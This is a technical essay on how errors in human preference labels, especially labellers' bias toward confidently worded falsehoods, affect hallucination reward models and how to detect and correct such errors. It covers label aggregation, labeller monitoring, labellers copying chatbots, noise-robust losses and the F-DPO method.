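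The full method estimates a separate error rate for each possible correct answer. This helps when people judge single outputs and miss hallucinations more often than they report ones that aren't there, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the method with majority voting over 60 runs. The method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often, or 3.0 to 3.5 points more often when no annotators were adversarial. The advantage grew to 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators' errors were mostly omissions.

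These methods assume that labellers err independently. Suppose Ana is right on all 100 pairs, while confident wording fools both Ben and Cleo on the same 20. The majority vote makes Ben and Cleo look perfect and Ana look 80% accurate. Dawid-Skene then gives them more weight than Ana, and repeating its steps never corrects the mistake.

Items with known answers can help when combining labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled examples to set the starting estimates for combining the answers of two AI classifiers. For hallucination labels, the known-answer items should include confidently stated falsehoods, and their answers should stay fixed as the estimates are updated. Otherwise, a large number of shared errors can pull the estimates back towards the majority answer.

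### Weighting methods for preference data

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applied a related method to preferences between the movements of simulated robots. The method measures how each person's choices vary with everyone else's and gives more weight to people whose choices follow the common pattern. The weights $v_i$ are the entries of the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the labels. With each choice $f_i$ recorded as +1 or −1, the combined label is the sign of $\sum_i v_i f_i$.

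The researchers simulated 100 crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 people, most of whom had error rates between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote was more accurate than the majority vote in about 90% of crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. It helped most when some people were much more accurate than others. In a crowd where the weighted labels were about four points more accurate, robots trained on them also performed better on all three tasks. The robots performed much the same when the two kinds of label were about equally accurate.

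These results don't transfer easily to hallucination labels. Chhan and colleagues used no real people, and every member of a crowd labelled every pair. At 15 labels per pair, 10,000 labels cover only about 667 pairs. The method also assumes that most people judge by the right standard.

It can, however, reveal that a crowd contains two groups. When 11 simulated people rewarded running forward and four rewarded jumping, the weights separated the groups early in training, but not after the robot had learned to do both, because the groups then preferred the same movements. Among hallucination labellers, a similar split might show that some count hedged guesses as errors and others don't. The developer would still have to decide which group was following the instructions.

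A newer method estimates the reward scores and the labellers' reliability together. Shejole and Agarwal (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add a competence $\beta_w$ for each worker to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{worker } w \text{ prefers A}) = \sigma(\beta_w(r_A-r_B))$$

A labeller with a competence of 0 is guessing. In experiments, the method remained robust when some labellers guessed or deliberately chose badly. It may suit preference collections better than Dawid-Skene, because scores learned from other pairs can show that a labeller is unreliable. But if most labellers favour confident outputs, the scores will be biased the same way, and a careful labeller will look incompetent.

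Ghafouri and colleagues propose giving more weight to labellers whose choices stay consistent over time and when the options are reordered or reworded (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). This would reduce the influence of people who click at random. But consistent labellers can still be wrong, so accuracy on items with known answers is a better basis for weighting hallucination labels.

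### Checking labellers while they work

Labellers who passed the qualification test can become tired or careless, so the developer needs to mix items with known answers into the paid work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these items should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary pairs. In their experiments on Prolific, such items were better than the usual attention checks at revealing how people were working. Their mathematical model also suggests that adding checks brings slower gains than ordinary statistics would predict, because labellers adjust their effort to the test.

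If known-answer items make up 5% of the work, a labeller who does 540 items sees 27 of them, but one who does 30 sees only one or two, so it is better to put more of them near the start. A rule that pauses anyone who gets fewer than 14 of 20 right would catch 75% of labellers whose accuracy is 60%, and wrongly pause 7% of those whose accuracy is 81%. If the developer repeats the test on every new batch of 20, a labeller with 81% accuracy has about an even chance of failing at least once in ten batches. The labellers who do the most work would therefore be wrongly paused most often, so later decisions should use their whole record.

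The following limits are a reasonable starting point:

| Check | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer items | Fewer than 14 of the first 20 correct | Pause the person's work and read the wrong answers |
| Position | Same side chosen on more than 65 of 100 pairs, leaving out ties | Show some pairs again with the sides swapped |
| Time | Median too short to read both outputs | Add known-answer items before deciding |
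| Share of the collection | 5% of all labels | Offer new pairs to other people |

The position check works only if the interface randomises which side each output appears on. An unbiased labeller would exceed the check's limit about once in 500 tries. LLaVA-RLHF's busiest labeller did 4,006 items. The 5% cap would have stopped that person at 500 of the 10,000 labels. The developer can raise the cap for someone with excellent known-answer results, but any undetected habit of that person's will then affect more of the data.

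When the developer removes a labeller, the reason determines which labels to replace. If the labeller began rushing in the third week, the labels made since the last check they passed need replacing. If they misunderstood a rule from the beginning, every pair they labelled that the rule applies to needs a new label. The developer should still pay for the work, since an honest labeller can fail a check by chance.

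Some projects have done very little of this. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic banned only a few crowdworkers from its 2022 collection, for giving very poor data. Anthropic let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so it had less basis for judging a worker's label wrong than a developer who asks about hallucinations.

### When removing a labeller biases the result

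*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much one rater can change a result. Eight people compared an AI model's ordinary replies with replies it wrote after being instructed to make useful suggestions that the user hadn't requested. They preferred the replies written with these instructions in 79.9% of the 144 comparisons that weren't ties. One rater, who spent a median of 20 seconds per item, preferred them in only 4 of 20. Before collecting any data, the researchers had set a rule to exclude anyone with a median below 60 seconds. Applying it raised the result to 89.5%, but they kept 79.9% as the main result and reported the higher figure as a check.

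Setting the rule in advance prevented the researchers from choosing a time limit that improved their result. But the fast rater probably wasn't guessing, since a guesser would have only a 0.6% chance of choosing the second kind four or fewer times out of 20. This person may have quickly but consistently preferred the simpler reply. If people with that preference also tend to read faster, a time limit removes their opinions along with careless work.

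Fast hallucination labels are easier to defend because the developer can test the labeller on items with known answers. Someone who takes 20 seconds per item and gets 90% of the known-answer items right should stay. Any minimum time should also depend on the length of the outputs, or it will penalise people who happened to get short ones.

Excluding labellers because of their answers can cause a worse bias. In a separate study, Harfi and colleagues compared people's ratings with those of an AI judge, and excluded anyone whose agreement with that judge was close to chance. This removed one person and raised agreement (kappa) from 0.48 to 0.50. The effect was small, and the researchers acknowledge it, but the rule removes the people whose ratings would be evidence against the judge. Removing hallucination labellers because they disagree with the majority or the current reward model has the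 same flaw.

### Labellers who use AI tools

A labeller can also pass every check by copying a chatbot's answers. Veselovsky and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise text and estimated in 2023 that up to 46% used a model, as Xu and Malkin (2026) recount in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. Veselovsky's group then studied Prolific workers in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that up to 24% of participants still used a model when told not to.

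Those figures are weak evidence about other work, because summarising text is an obvious job for a chatbot. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide much broader evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, with records of 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once, but they had used it on only 1% of submissions, and that rate hadn't risen in over three years.

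The rate of AI use in hallucination labelling may be higher than 1%. Most of these workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't collect, and AI use was more common in longer and better-paid tasks. Just 5% of workers made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. Among 28 labellers, 5% is one or two people. If one of them did as much work as LLaVA-RLHF's busiest labeller, a chatbot could supply a quarter or more of the labels.

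Participants' use of AI varies greatly by platform. In 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same short survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, accepting only people with an approval rate above 98%. About 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk appeared to use AI, based on copying and pasting or their own admissions. Some of those Mechanical Turk workers have probably since moved to other sites.

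AI use is hard to detect when labellers answer with a click. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowdworkers. Those who had noticed AI use most often mentioned the writing style and unusually fast completion. A click has no writing style, and Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. A minimum time per item would not have caught them.

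Prolific's check for AI-assisted answers works only on free-text questions, but half of the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' study involved choices, ratings or other restricted answers. In February 2026, Prolific added a check that covers every type of question, but it is designed to detect automated systems and not people who select the answer a chatbot gave them. Asking labellers to type a short reason for each choice would let the developer use the free-text check as well.

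When labellers use AI, their agreement can rise even as their majority votes become less accurate. Suppose labellers are right 81% of the time on their own, and half of them start copying the same chatbot, which is right 85% of the time and always gives the same answer to the same pair. Suppose also that all other errors are independent.

| Measure | Nobody uses the chatbot | Half use it |
|---|---|---|
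| Average accuracy of one label | 81% | 83% |
| Agreement between two labellers | 69% | 78% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 90.5% | 88% |

The individual labels improve, but two people who copy the same chatbot contribute only one judgement between them. If that judgement is wrong, they outvote the third person. The developer sees agreement rise and may conclude that quality has improved. Dawid-Skene can make the problem worse, because the chatbot's users give the same answers and so appear more reliable than they are.

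Known-answer items won't expose labellers who copy a chatbot's answers if the chatbot gets those items right. The developer can run several current chatbots on the known-answer items and keep some that the chatbots get wrong but careful people get right. A labeller who repeatedly gives a chatbot's wrong answers to these items but does well on the rest is probably copying it.

Banning AI help may not be the best policy. About half of the researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' question about it accepted such help in some situations, including factual tasks. A developer could let labellers use a chatbot to find sources, provided they report it and check the sources themselves. If two labellers report that they took their answer from the same chatbot, the developer should count their answers as one vote.

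## What wrong labels do to the reward model

Testing labellers, combining their votes and monitoring their work all reduce the number of wrong labels, but some will remain. A reward model can recover from a large share of random errors if it has enough training data. More data doesn't help with errors that labellers share, because the reward model learns those errors too.

### Random and shared errors

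Suppose labellers reverse a share $e$ of the labels at random. If one description in a pair undoubtedly has fewer hallucinations, it still wins only $1-e$ of the comparisons. The score gap that best fits such labels is

$$\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

With perfect labels, this gap would keep growing during training. If labellers reverse 19% of the labels, the gap approaches 1.45, even when one output clearly hallucinates less. A 19% error rate would produce LLaVA-RLHF's 69% agreement if all pairs were equally hard.

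By the same reasoning, if the better output in a closer pair would win a share $p$ of comparisons without the reversals, it wins $e + (1-2e)p$ with them.

| Gap without reversed labels | Gap with 10% reversed | With 19% reversed | With 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.38 | 0.39 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 1.45 | 0.41 |

The reward model still scores the better output higher as long as labellers reverse fewer than half of the labels. This is enough if a developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several outputs. But reversals shrink large gaps between scores more than small ones. With 19% of labels reversed, a gap that should be four times as large as another is only 2.3 times as large. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap, so the reversals weaken the training signal against the worst hallucinations.

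These figures assume unlimited data. If a fraction $e$ of labels are reversed, it takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to be equally sure which of two outputs of similar quality is better. With 19% reversed, it takes 2.6 times as many, with 30% about 6 times, and with 40% 25 times. A rare kind of hallucination, such as a misread clock, may decide only five pairs in a whole collection, and the labels on those five could easily favour the wrong outputs.

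The next table gives the chance that most labels on one kind of pair are right. In the last column, 60% of labellers believe a confident falsehood.

| Labels on this kind of pair | 19% wrong at random | 60% wrong because of confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 40% |
| 5 | 95% | 32% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 15% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

Two collections of labels can have the same overall error rate even if the errors are random in one and shared in the other. Suppose 19% of labels are wrong in each. In the first, the errors fall at random on all pairs, and a reward model with enough data can learn the right order everywhere. In the second, all the errors fall on the quarter of pairs with a confident falsehood, where 76% of labels are wrong. A reward model that fits those labels well will get that quarter wrong.

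Some evidence suggests that training passes such errors on. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers overlooked most errors in assertive text. They also found preliminary signs that training on people's preference scores makes outputs disproportionately more assertive. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, describes a related weakness in reward models, an over-reliance on length, structure and style, and examines its connection with biases in the training data.

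### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Wrong labels in the validation set also limit how accurate a reward model can appear. LLaVA-RLHF's reward model matched 65% of validation labels, and labellers agreed with each other 69% of the time. The highest score a reward model could have reached on these labels may still be well above 69%.

Suppose labellers are interchangeable and judge each pair independently. On a given pair, a share $q \ge 1/2$ of them would choose the more popular output, so two labellers agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. A reward model does best by always picking the more popular output, which matches a single label with probability $q$. Its highest possible accuracy against single labels is therefore $\bar q$, the average of $q$ over all pairs.

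This average can't be lower than the agreement rate $A$. On each pair, the difference between $q$ and the chance of agreement is $(2q-1)(1-q)$, which is never negative when $q$ is between one half and 1. There is also an upper limit. Because the average of a square is at least the square of the average, $A$ is at least $\bar q^2 + (1-\bar q)^2$. Solving for $\bar q$ gives

$$A \le \bar q \le \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

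When two labellers agree on 69% of pairs, the highest score a reward model can be expected to reach against their labels is between 69% and 81%. The lower figure applies if labellers are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair, and the upper figure applies if they split in the same proportion on every pair. A score of 65% is therefore 4 to 16 points below the maximum, before allowing for a sampling error of about 4 points on 500 validation pairs.

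The agreement rate has sampling error. If LLaVA-RLHF's team measured it on only 100 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 78%, and the ceiling from 60% to 87%. The labellers also weren't interchangeable. One person supplied at least a quarter of the labels, and a reward model that learned that person's habits could score higher than the agreement between different people would suggest.

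The share of pairs that the reward model really gets right is a separate question. If it is right on a share $t$ of pairs and labellers reverse a share $e$ of validation labels at random, it matches $t(1-e) + (1-t)e$ of the labels. Setting this to 65% with $e$ at 19% gives a true accuracy of about 74%, with a margin of about 7 points. Other explanations of the 69% agreement give different answers:

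| Explanation of the 69% agreement | What a score of 65% would mean |
|---|---|
| Every pair equally hard, with random errors | Right on 74% of pairs |
| 38% of pairs clear, 62% coin tosses | Right on 89% of the clear pairs |
| The popular choice is wrong on 30% of pairs | Right on anything from 44% to 96% of pairs |

The last range is so wide because a reward model that disagrees with a label may be right. If it disagrees with the majority of labellers mostly where they are wrong, it is more accurate than they are. A validation set with known answers would show whether this is the case, but LLaVA-RLHF had none.

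### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Researchers can measure the effect of wrong labels by introducing some on purpose. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for chat replies. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, so they knew the right label for every pair. They made 5% to 50% of the labels wrong by reversing labels at random, by reversing mostly those for pairs with similar scores, or by adding random errors to the scores.

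Gao and colleagues then trained a small language model on the labels with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss but needs no separate reward model. It instead bases an output's score on how much more probable training has made that output. The researchers measured the trained model's win rate, the share of prompts on which its output beat the original model's.

At error rates below 30%, each extra 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, 10 extra points of error could lower it by 20 to 30. This fits the calculation above, since raising the share of reversed labels from 30% to 40% quadruples the number needed to be sure of the order. The kind of error made little difference, but none of the three kinds favoured a feature such as confident wording, so the finding is little evidence about the effect of errors that labellers share.

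*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) also tested DPO and found that win rates fell at a similar pace. Other experiments trained reward models. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed up to half of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and trained reward models of two sizes. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted the training labels of reward models and tested the models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. *PaTaRM* (2025) ran the same test with 10% to 50% of labels reversed.

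| Work | What the researchers trained | Altered labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Language model, with DPO | 45% wrong | Win rate still above 50% |
| *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* | Language model, with DPO | 0%, 20% and 40% reversed | Win rates of 85.4%, 80.4% and 69.8% on HH-RLHF |
| Wu | Reward model, 86 million parameters | 10% reversed | Accuracy down 0.9 points |
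| Wu | Reward model, 86 million parameters | 16% reversed | Average score gap halved |
| Wu | Reward model, 2 billion parameters | 33% reversed | Average score gap halved |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | Reward model | 25% random | Accuracy down from 84.3% to 80.4% |
| *PaTaRM* | Bradley-Terry reward model | 50% reversed | Accuracy no better than chance |

Some of the differences come from how the researchers counted errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a reward model trained on "100%" random noise scored close to chance. Reversing every label would have taught the model to prefer the worse output, so the noise must have replaced labels with random ones. About half of the random labels in a two-way comparison are right by chance, so 25% noise probably means about one label in eight was wrong.

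Accuracy is also a poor indicator of wrong training labels. Wu's small reward model still matched over 61% of test labels when 30% of its training labels were reversed, although its average gap had more than halved. The test labels came from the same collection and also contain errors, so measured accuracy falls by less than true accuracy. If a quarter of the test labels are randomly wrong, a measured drop of 0.9 points corresponds to a true drop of 1.8.

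Individual scores changed more than you would expect from the average accuracy. With 10% of training labels reversed, Wu's reward model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, though retraining alone would account for some of these changes. The correlation between an output's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. So even random errors can give a reward model a systematic preference, because it relies more on simple features such as length when the labels are less informative.

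PaTaRM found nearly the opposite for a different kind of reward model, one that judges outputs against written criteria. That model did better with 10% to 20% of labels reversed than with none, perhaps because the errors kept it from relying on superficial patterns. Wu's result is more relevant here because the ordinary Bradley-Terry model more closely resembles LLaVA-RLHF's reward model.

Wu and Gao disagree about how much harm errors on close pairs do. Gao and colleagues found that errors concentrated on close pairs did no more harm than random errors at the same rate. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward model lost nearly all of its signal, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left the signal mostly intact. One likely reason for the difference is that Gao's errors made labels on close pairs unreliable, while Wu's made all of them wrong,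 so the model learned a consistent but false pattern. This can't be the whole explanation, because reversing all the labels on the clearest pairs should then have done just as much harm.

Wu also checked whether the damage affects the choice of outputs. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the reply it scored highest. The reward model trained with half of the labels reversed chose no better than chance, according to scores from the one trained on the original labels. Yet its own scores for the selected replies kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would think the choices were improving.

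Wrong labels can go unnoticed for a long time. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People discovered the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release, and correcting the ratings changed the preferred output in nearly half of the examples.

### Training methods that allow for errors

The simplest remedy is label smoothing, which treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right. With an assumed error rate $\varepsilon$ and a score difference $d$ between the chosen and rejected outputs, the loss becomes

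$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 19%, this loss is smallest at a gap $d$ of 1.45, so no single label can push the gap beyond that. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes the DPO version as training towards a desired level of confidence in the labels. Smoothing makes it harder for a model to memorise individual wrong labels, which is useful when data are scarce. But it doesn't correct the shrinkage that reversed labels cause. If 19% really are reversed, smoothing by the same amount lowers the largest possible gap further, from 1.45 to 0.81.

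Another loss tries to remove the effect of the reversals. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for DPO, where $L$ is the ordinary loss for the recorded label and $L'$ is the loss if the label were the other way round:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a 19% error rate, this correction counts the loss for the recorded label about 1.31 times and subtracts about 0.31 times the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over many labels, the errors cancel and leave the loss that perfect labels would give. But for any single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two outputs' scores grows, so a model can still overfit. The correction also works only if the developer knows the error rate and it is the same for all pairs. The guide suggests that 5% to 20% covers most real collections. Gao and colleagues cite a range of 19% to 37%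 for crowdworkers comparing chatbot answers, so the guide's range may be too low.

A developer can also put the reversals into the predicted probability:

$$-\log\left[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\sigma(-d)\right]$$

This limits how much an improbable label can affect training. If the reward model scores one output 4 points higher and the label favours the other, the ordinary loss is 4.02. With $\varepsilon$ at 19% it is 1.60, and it can never exceed 1.66. Such a label therefore has little effect on the reward model, whether the label is wrong or would have corrected the model's mistake.

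Methods that reduce the influence of improbable labels can work well in tests. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, one such method, Dr. DPO, had a win rate of 81.6% with 40% of HH-RLHF labels reversed, compared with 69.8% for ordinary DPO. It also led with no labels reversed (88.2% against 85.4%), so not all of its lead comes from resisting the added errors.

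*RE-PO* (2025), which also reduces the weight of suspect labels, gives an example in which the prompt asked for a single category number. The chosen answer began with the right number but then added a long list of irrelevant and often false classifications. The rejected answer gave the number and a short explanation. The method estimated only a 3.7% chance that the label was right.

In real collections, some pairs are more likely to be mislabelled than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore estimates a separate chance of reversal for each pair from features such as length. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports that its own method did better than other noise-resistant methods on labels reversed according to length, so that shorter answers tended to win. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each labeller is and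 gives more weight to pairs with reliable labels. Like Dawid-Skene, it infers the true preference from the labels themselves.

None of these methods can detect a shared preference for confident wording from the labels alone. If confident outputs usually win, the reason could be that they are more accurate or that labellers trust them too much, and the labels would look the same either way. The developer can use known-answer items to learn, for example, that labellers are wrong on 60% of confident falsehoods. But to correct the other labels, the developer would have to know which confident outputs are false, which is what the labels were collected to find out.

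### Removing suspect labels

A developer can remove pairs that look unreliable instead of changing the loss. Gao and colleagues tried removing pairs whose two outputs had similar scores. This didn't help when labels were reversed at random, because the remaining pairs had the same share of wrong labels. It did help when errors fell mainly on close pairs, even though it removed over half of the data. The researchers decided what to remove using their truth model, which a real developer doesn't have.

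An ordinary reward model may not show which pairs labellers dispute. *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models, even when trained on every individual label, gave similar score gaps to pairs that divided labellers and pairs on which they largely agreed. The developer therefore needs several labels per pair to find the disputed ones. Wang and colleagues propose keeping the disputed pairs and having the reward model predict a range of possible scores. In their tests, the predicted scores formed more separate clusters as disagreement between people increased. A developer could use this to choose which outputs to send back for checking.

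Automatic estimates of the number of wrong labels also need care. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a tool that flagged as suspicious 1.4% of the labels in one safety collection, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a collection of human preferences. If 48% of SHP's labels were wrong, the labels as a whole would be almost pure noise. More likely, the tool could not predict what those people preferred.

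Pan and colleagues' method leaves out labels that are inconsistent with the labels of outputs with similar meanings. This is risky for hallucination, because descriptions that differ only in one checkable fact have nearly the same meaning. The method could discard the labels that teach the reward model to use the picture.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. They trained a language model with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its outputs with a separate reward model. The table shows average scores for three of the methods.

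| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs that most of six reward models dispute | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the labels on those pairs instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Reverse labels that GPT-4o disputes | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels. Yeh and Li read some of the disputed pairs and found that many had a vague prompt or two poor answers, which reversing the label can't fix. Some of the disputed labels were also correct. With another training method, however, removing pairs lowered the score on HelpSteer2 from 6.92 to 4.31.

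These were general preferences, and reward models did both the cleaning and the final scoring. Six reward models that all score confident text higher would contradict the labels of careful people who chose a hedged but true answer. Removing those pairs would make the collection worse, but a seventh reward model with the same bias might still give the result a higher score.

### Correcting labels with a factuality check

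Labellers are unlikely to correct many of their own mistakes. In a separate experiment, Wu asked 50 Prolific workers to explain their choices, but sometimes showed them the output they had rejected as though they had chosen it. The workers noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the output they had rejected. Correcting a label therefore requires checking the outputs again.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge to correct preference labels. The method, F-DPO, starts from about 80,000 existing pairs, and GPT-4o mini marks every answer as factual or hallucinated. The researchers also had a model add plausible errors to correct answers, then balanced the mixture to leave 45,000 pairs. F-DPO reverses the label if the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, and keeps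 it if both answers are factual or both are hallucinated.

F-DPO also changes the loss for pairs with exactly one factual answer. If $m$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the factual answer, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta(m - 100))$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. Ordinary DPO has no 100 in this formula, so a pair matters less and less once the model prefers the right answer. With the 100, such a pair keeps nearly its full influence for much longer. That is helpful if GPT-4o mini marked the answers correctly. If it didn't, the mistake keeps its influence too.

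The table shows the share of test answers with a hallucination, for the five models on which the researchers tested the parts separately.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with reversed labels corrected | Full F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
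| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in four of these five models, as one would expect if some labels reward confident falsehoods. Correcting the labels helped all five, but for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B most of the improvement came from the change to the loss function. A smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, had a hallucination rate of 11.6% after F-DPO, compared with 9.8% before any training, although Chaduvula and colleagues describe the gains as consistent.

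GPT-4o mini also graded the test answers, so F-DPO trained the models on the judgments of the same model that later scored them. Any false statement that GPT-4o mini tends to mark as factual would count as factual in both training and testing. Its scores correlated well with people's on a sample (0.8), but people miss errors too. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with a fixed answer key, provides better evidence. Qwen2.5-14B answered 50.0% of its single-answer questions correctly before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. The gain from F-DPO is real but much smaller than the tenfold reduction in the table.

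Yeh and Li found that reversing labels based on one AI judge's verdicts made models worse, while Chaduvula and colleagues found that it made them better. The two projects used their judges differently. Yeh and Li had GPT-4o judge overall quality, where a disputed label is often a matter of taste. Chaduvula and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge only whether each answer was factual, and their method, F-DPO, reversed a label only if the chosen answer failed that check and the other passed. The projects also measured success differently, Yeh and Li by general quality and Chaduvula and colleagues by factuality.

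F-DPO would be less useful for labels of which output hallucinates less, because yes-or-no marks can't rank two descriptions that both contain errors. F-DPO leaves the labels on such pairs unchanged, even when they are wrong. A developer could have the judge count false claims instead, but false alarms would then reverse some correct labels. For descriptions of photographs, the judge would also need to see the image, and Chaduvula and colleagues tested F-DPO only on text.

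### From better labellers to a better reward model

No published study appears to have varied the qualification test or the pool of labellers and then trained a reward model on each resulting set of hallucination labels. The belief that better testing produces a better reward model rests on separate experiments, some showing that careful selection makes labellers agree more and others showing that fewer wrong labels make a better reward model. The connection between these findings is weak, because the labellers who agreed most with each other in the summary-rating study hardly agreed with experts.

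*PrefMoE* (2026) trained reward models for simulated movement tasks on preferences from 10 to 100 annotators, keeping the total number of pairs the same. Ordinary reward models did worse as the pool grew, because the annotators used different criteria. A reward model that can learn several criteria at once was almost unaffected. Hallucination labels should follow one criterion, so clearer instructions are a more natural solution than a more complicated reward model.

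In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025), Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues varied the training data of a reward model for hallucination. Their mixture had 9,400 pairs from LLaVA-RLHF, 5,700 from RLHF-V, 17,000 from POVID and 7,500 from SugarCrepe. They treated every pair as a better-grounded and a worse-grounded answer, although many LLaVA-RLHF labels may record helpfulness. For each sentence of a description, a multimodal model wrote 30 candidates, and the reward model helped to choose among them.

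| Training data for the reward model | Invented objects, as a share of all objects mentioned |
|---|---|
| No reward model | 15.1% |
| Original mixture | 5.3% |
| Original mixture plus 83,000 RLAIF-V pairs | 7.8% |
| The same, without the POVID pairs | 8.2% |

Adding the AI-judged pairs from RLAIF-V more than tripled the data but made the reward model less useful, so the source of the pairs can matter more than their number. This result doesn't show that the extra labels were wrong, because the collections also differ in their images, outputs and kinds of error.

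A developer could test this directly by giving the same pairs to two groups of labellers, one chosen with a five-question test and the other with a longer test that includes confident falsehoods. The developer would train the same reward model several times on each set of labels and compare the results on pairs with known answers. Distinguishing a true accuracy of 74% from one of 79% would take about 1,100 such pairs, or fewer if the two reward models mostly get the same pairs right. At LLaVA-RLHF's prices, labelling 10,000 pairs twice would cost between $6,000 and $10,000, plus the cost of establishing the known answers.
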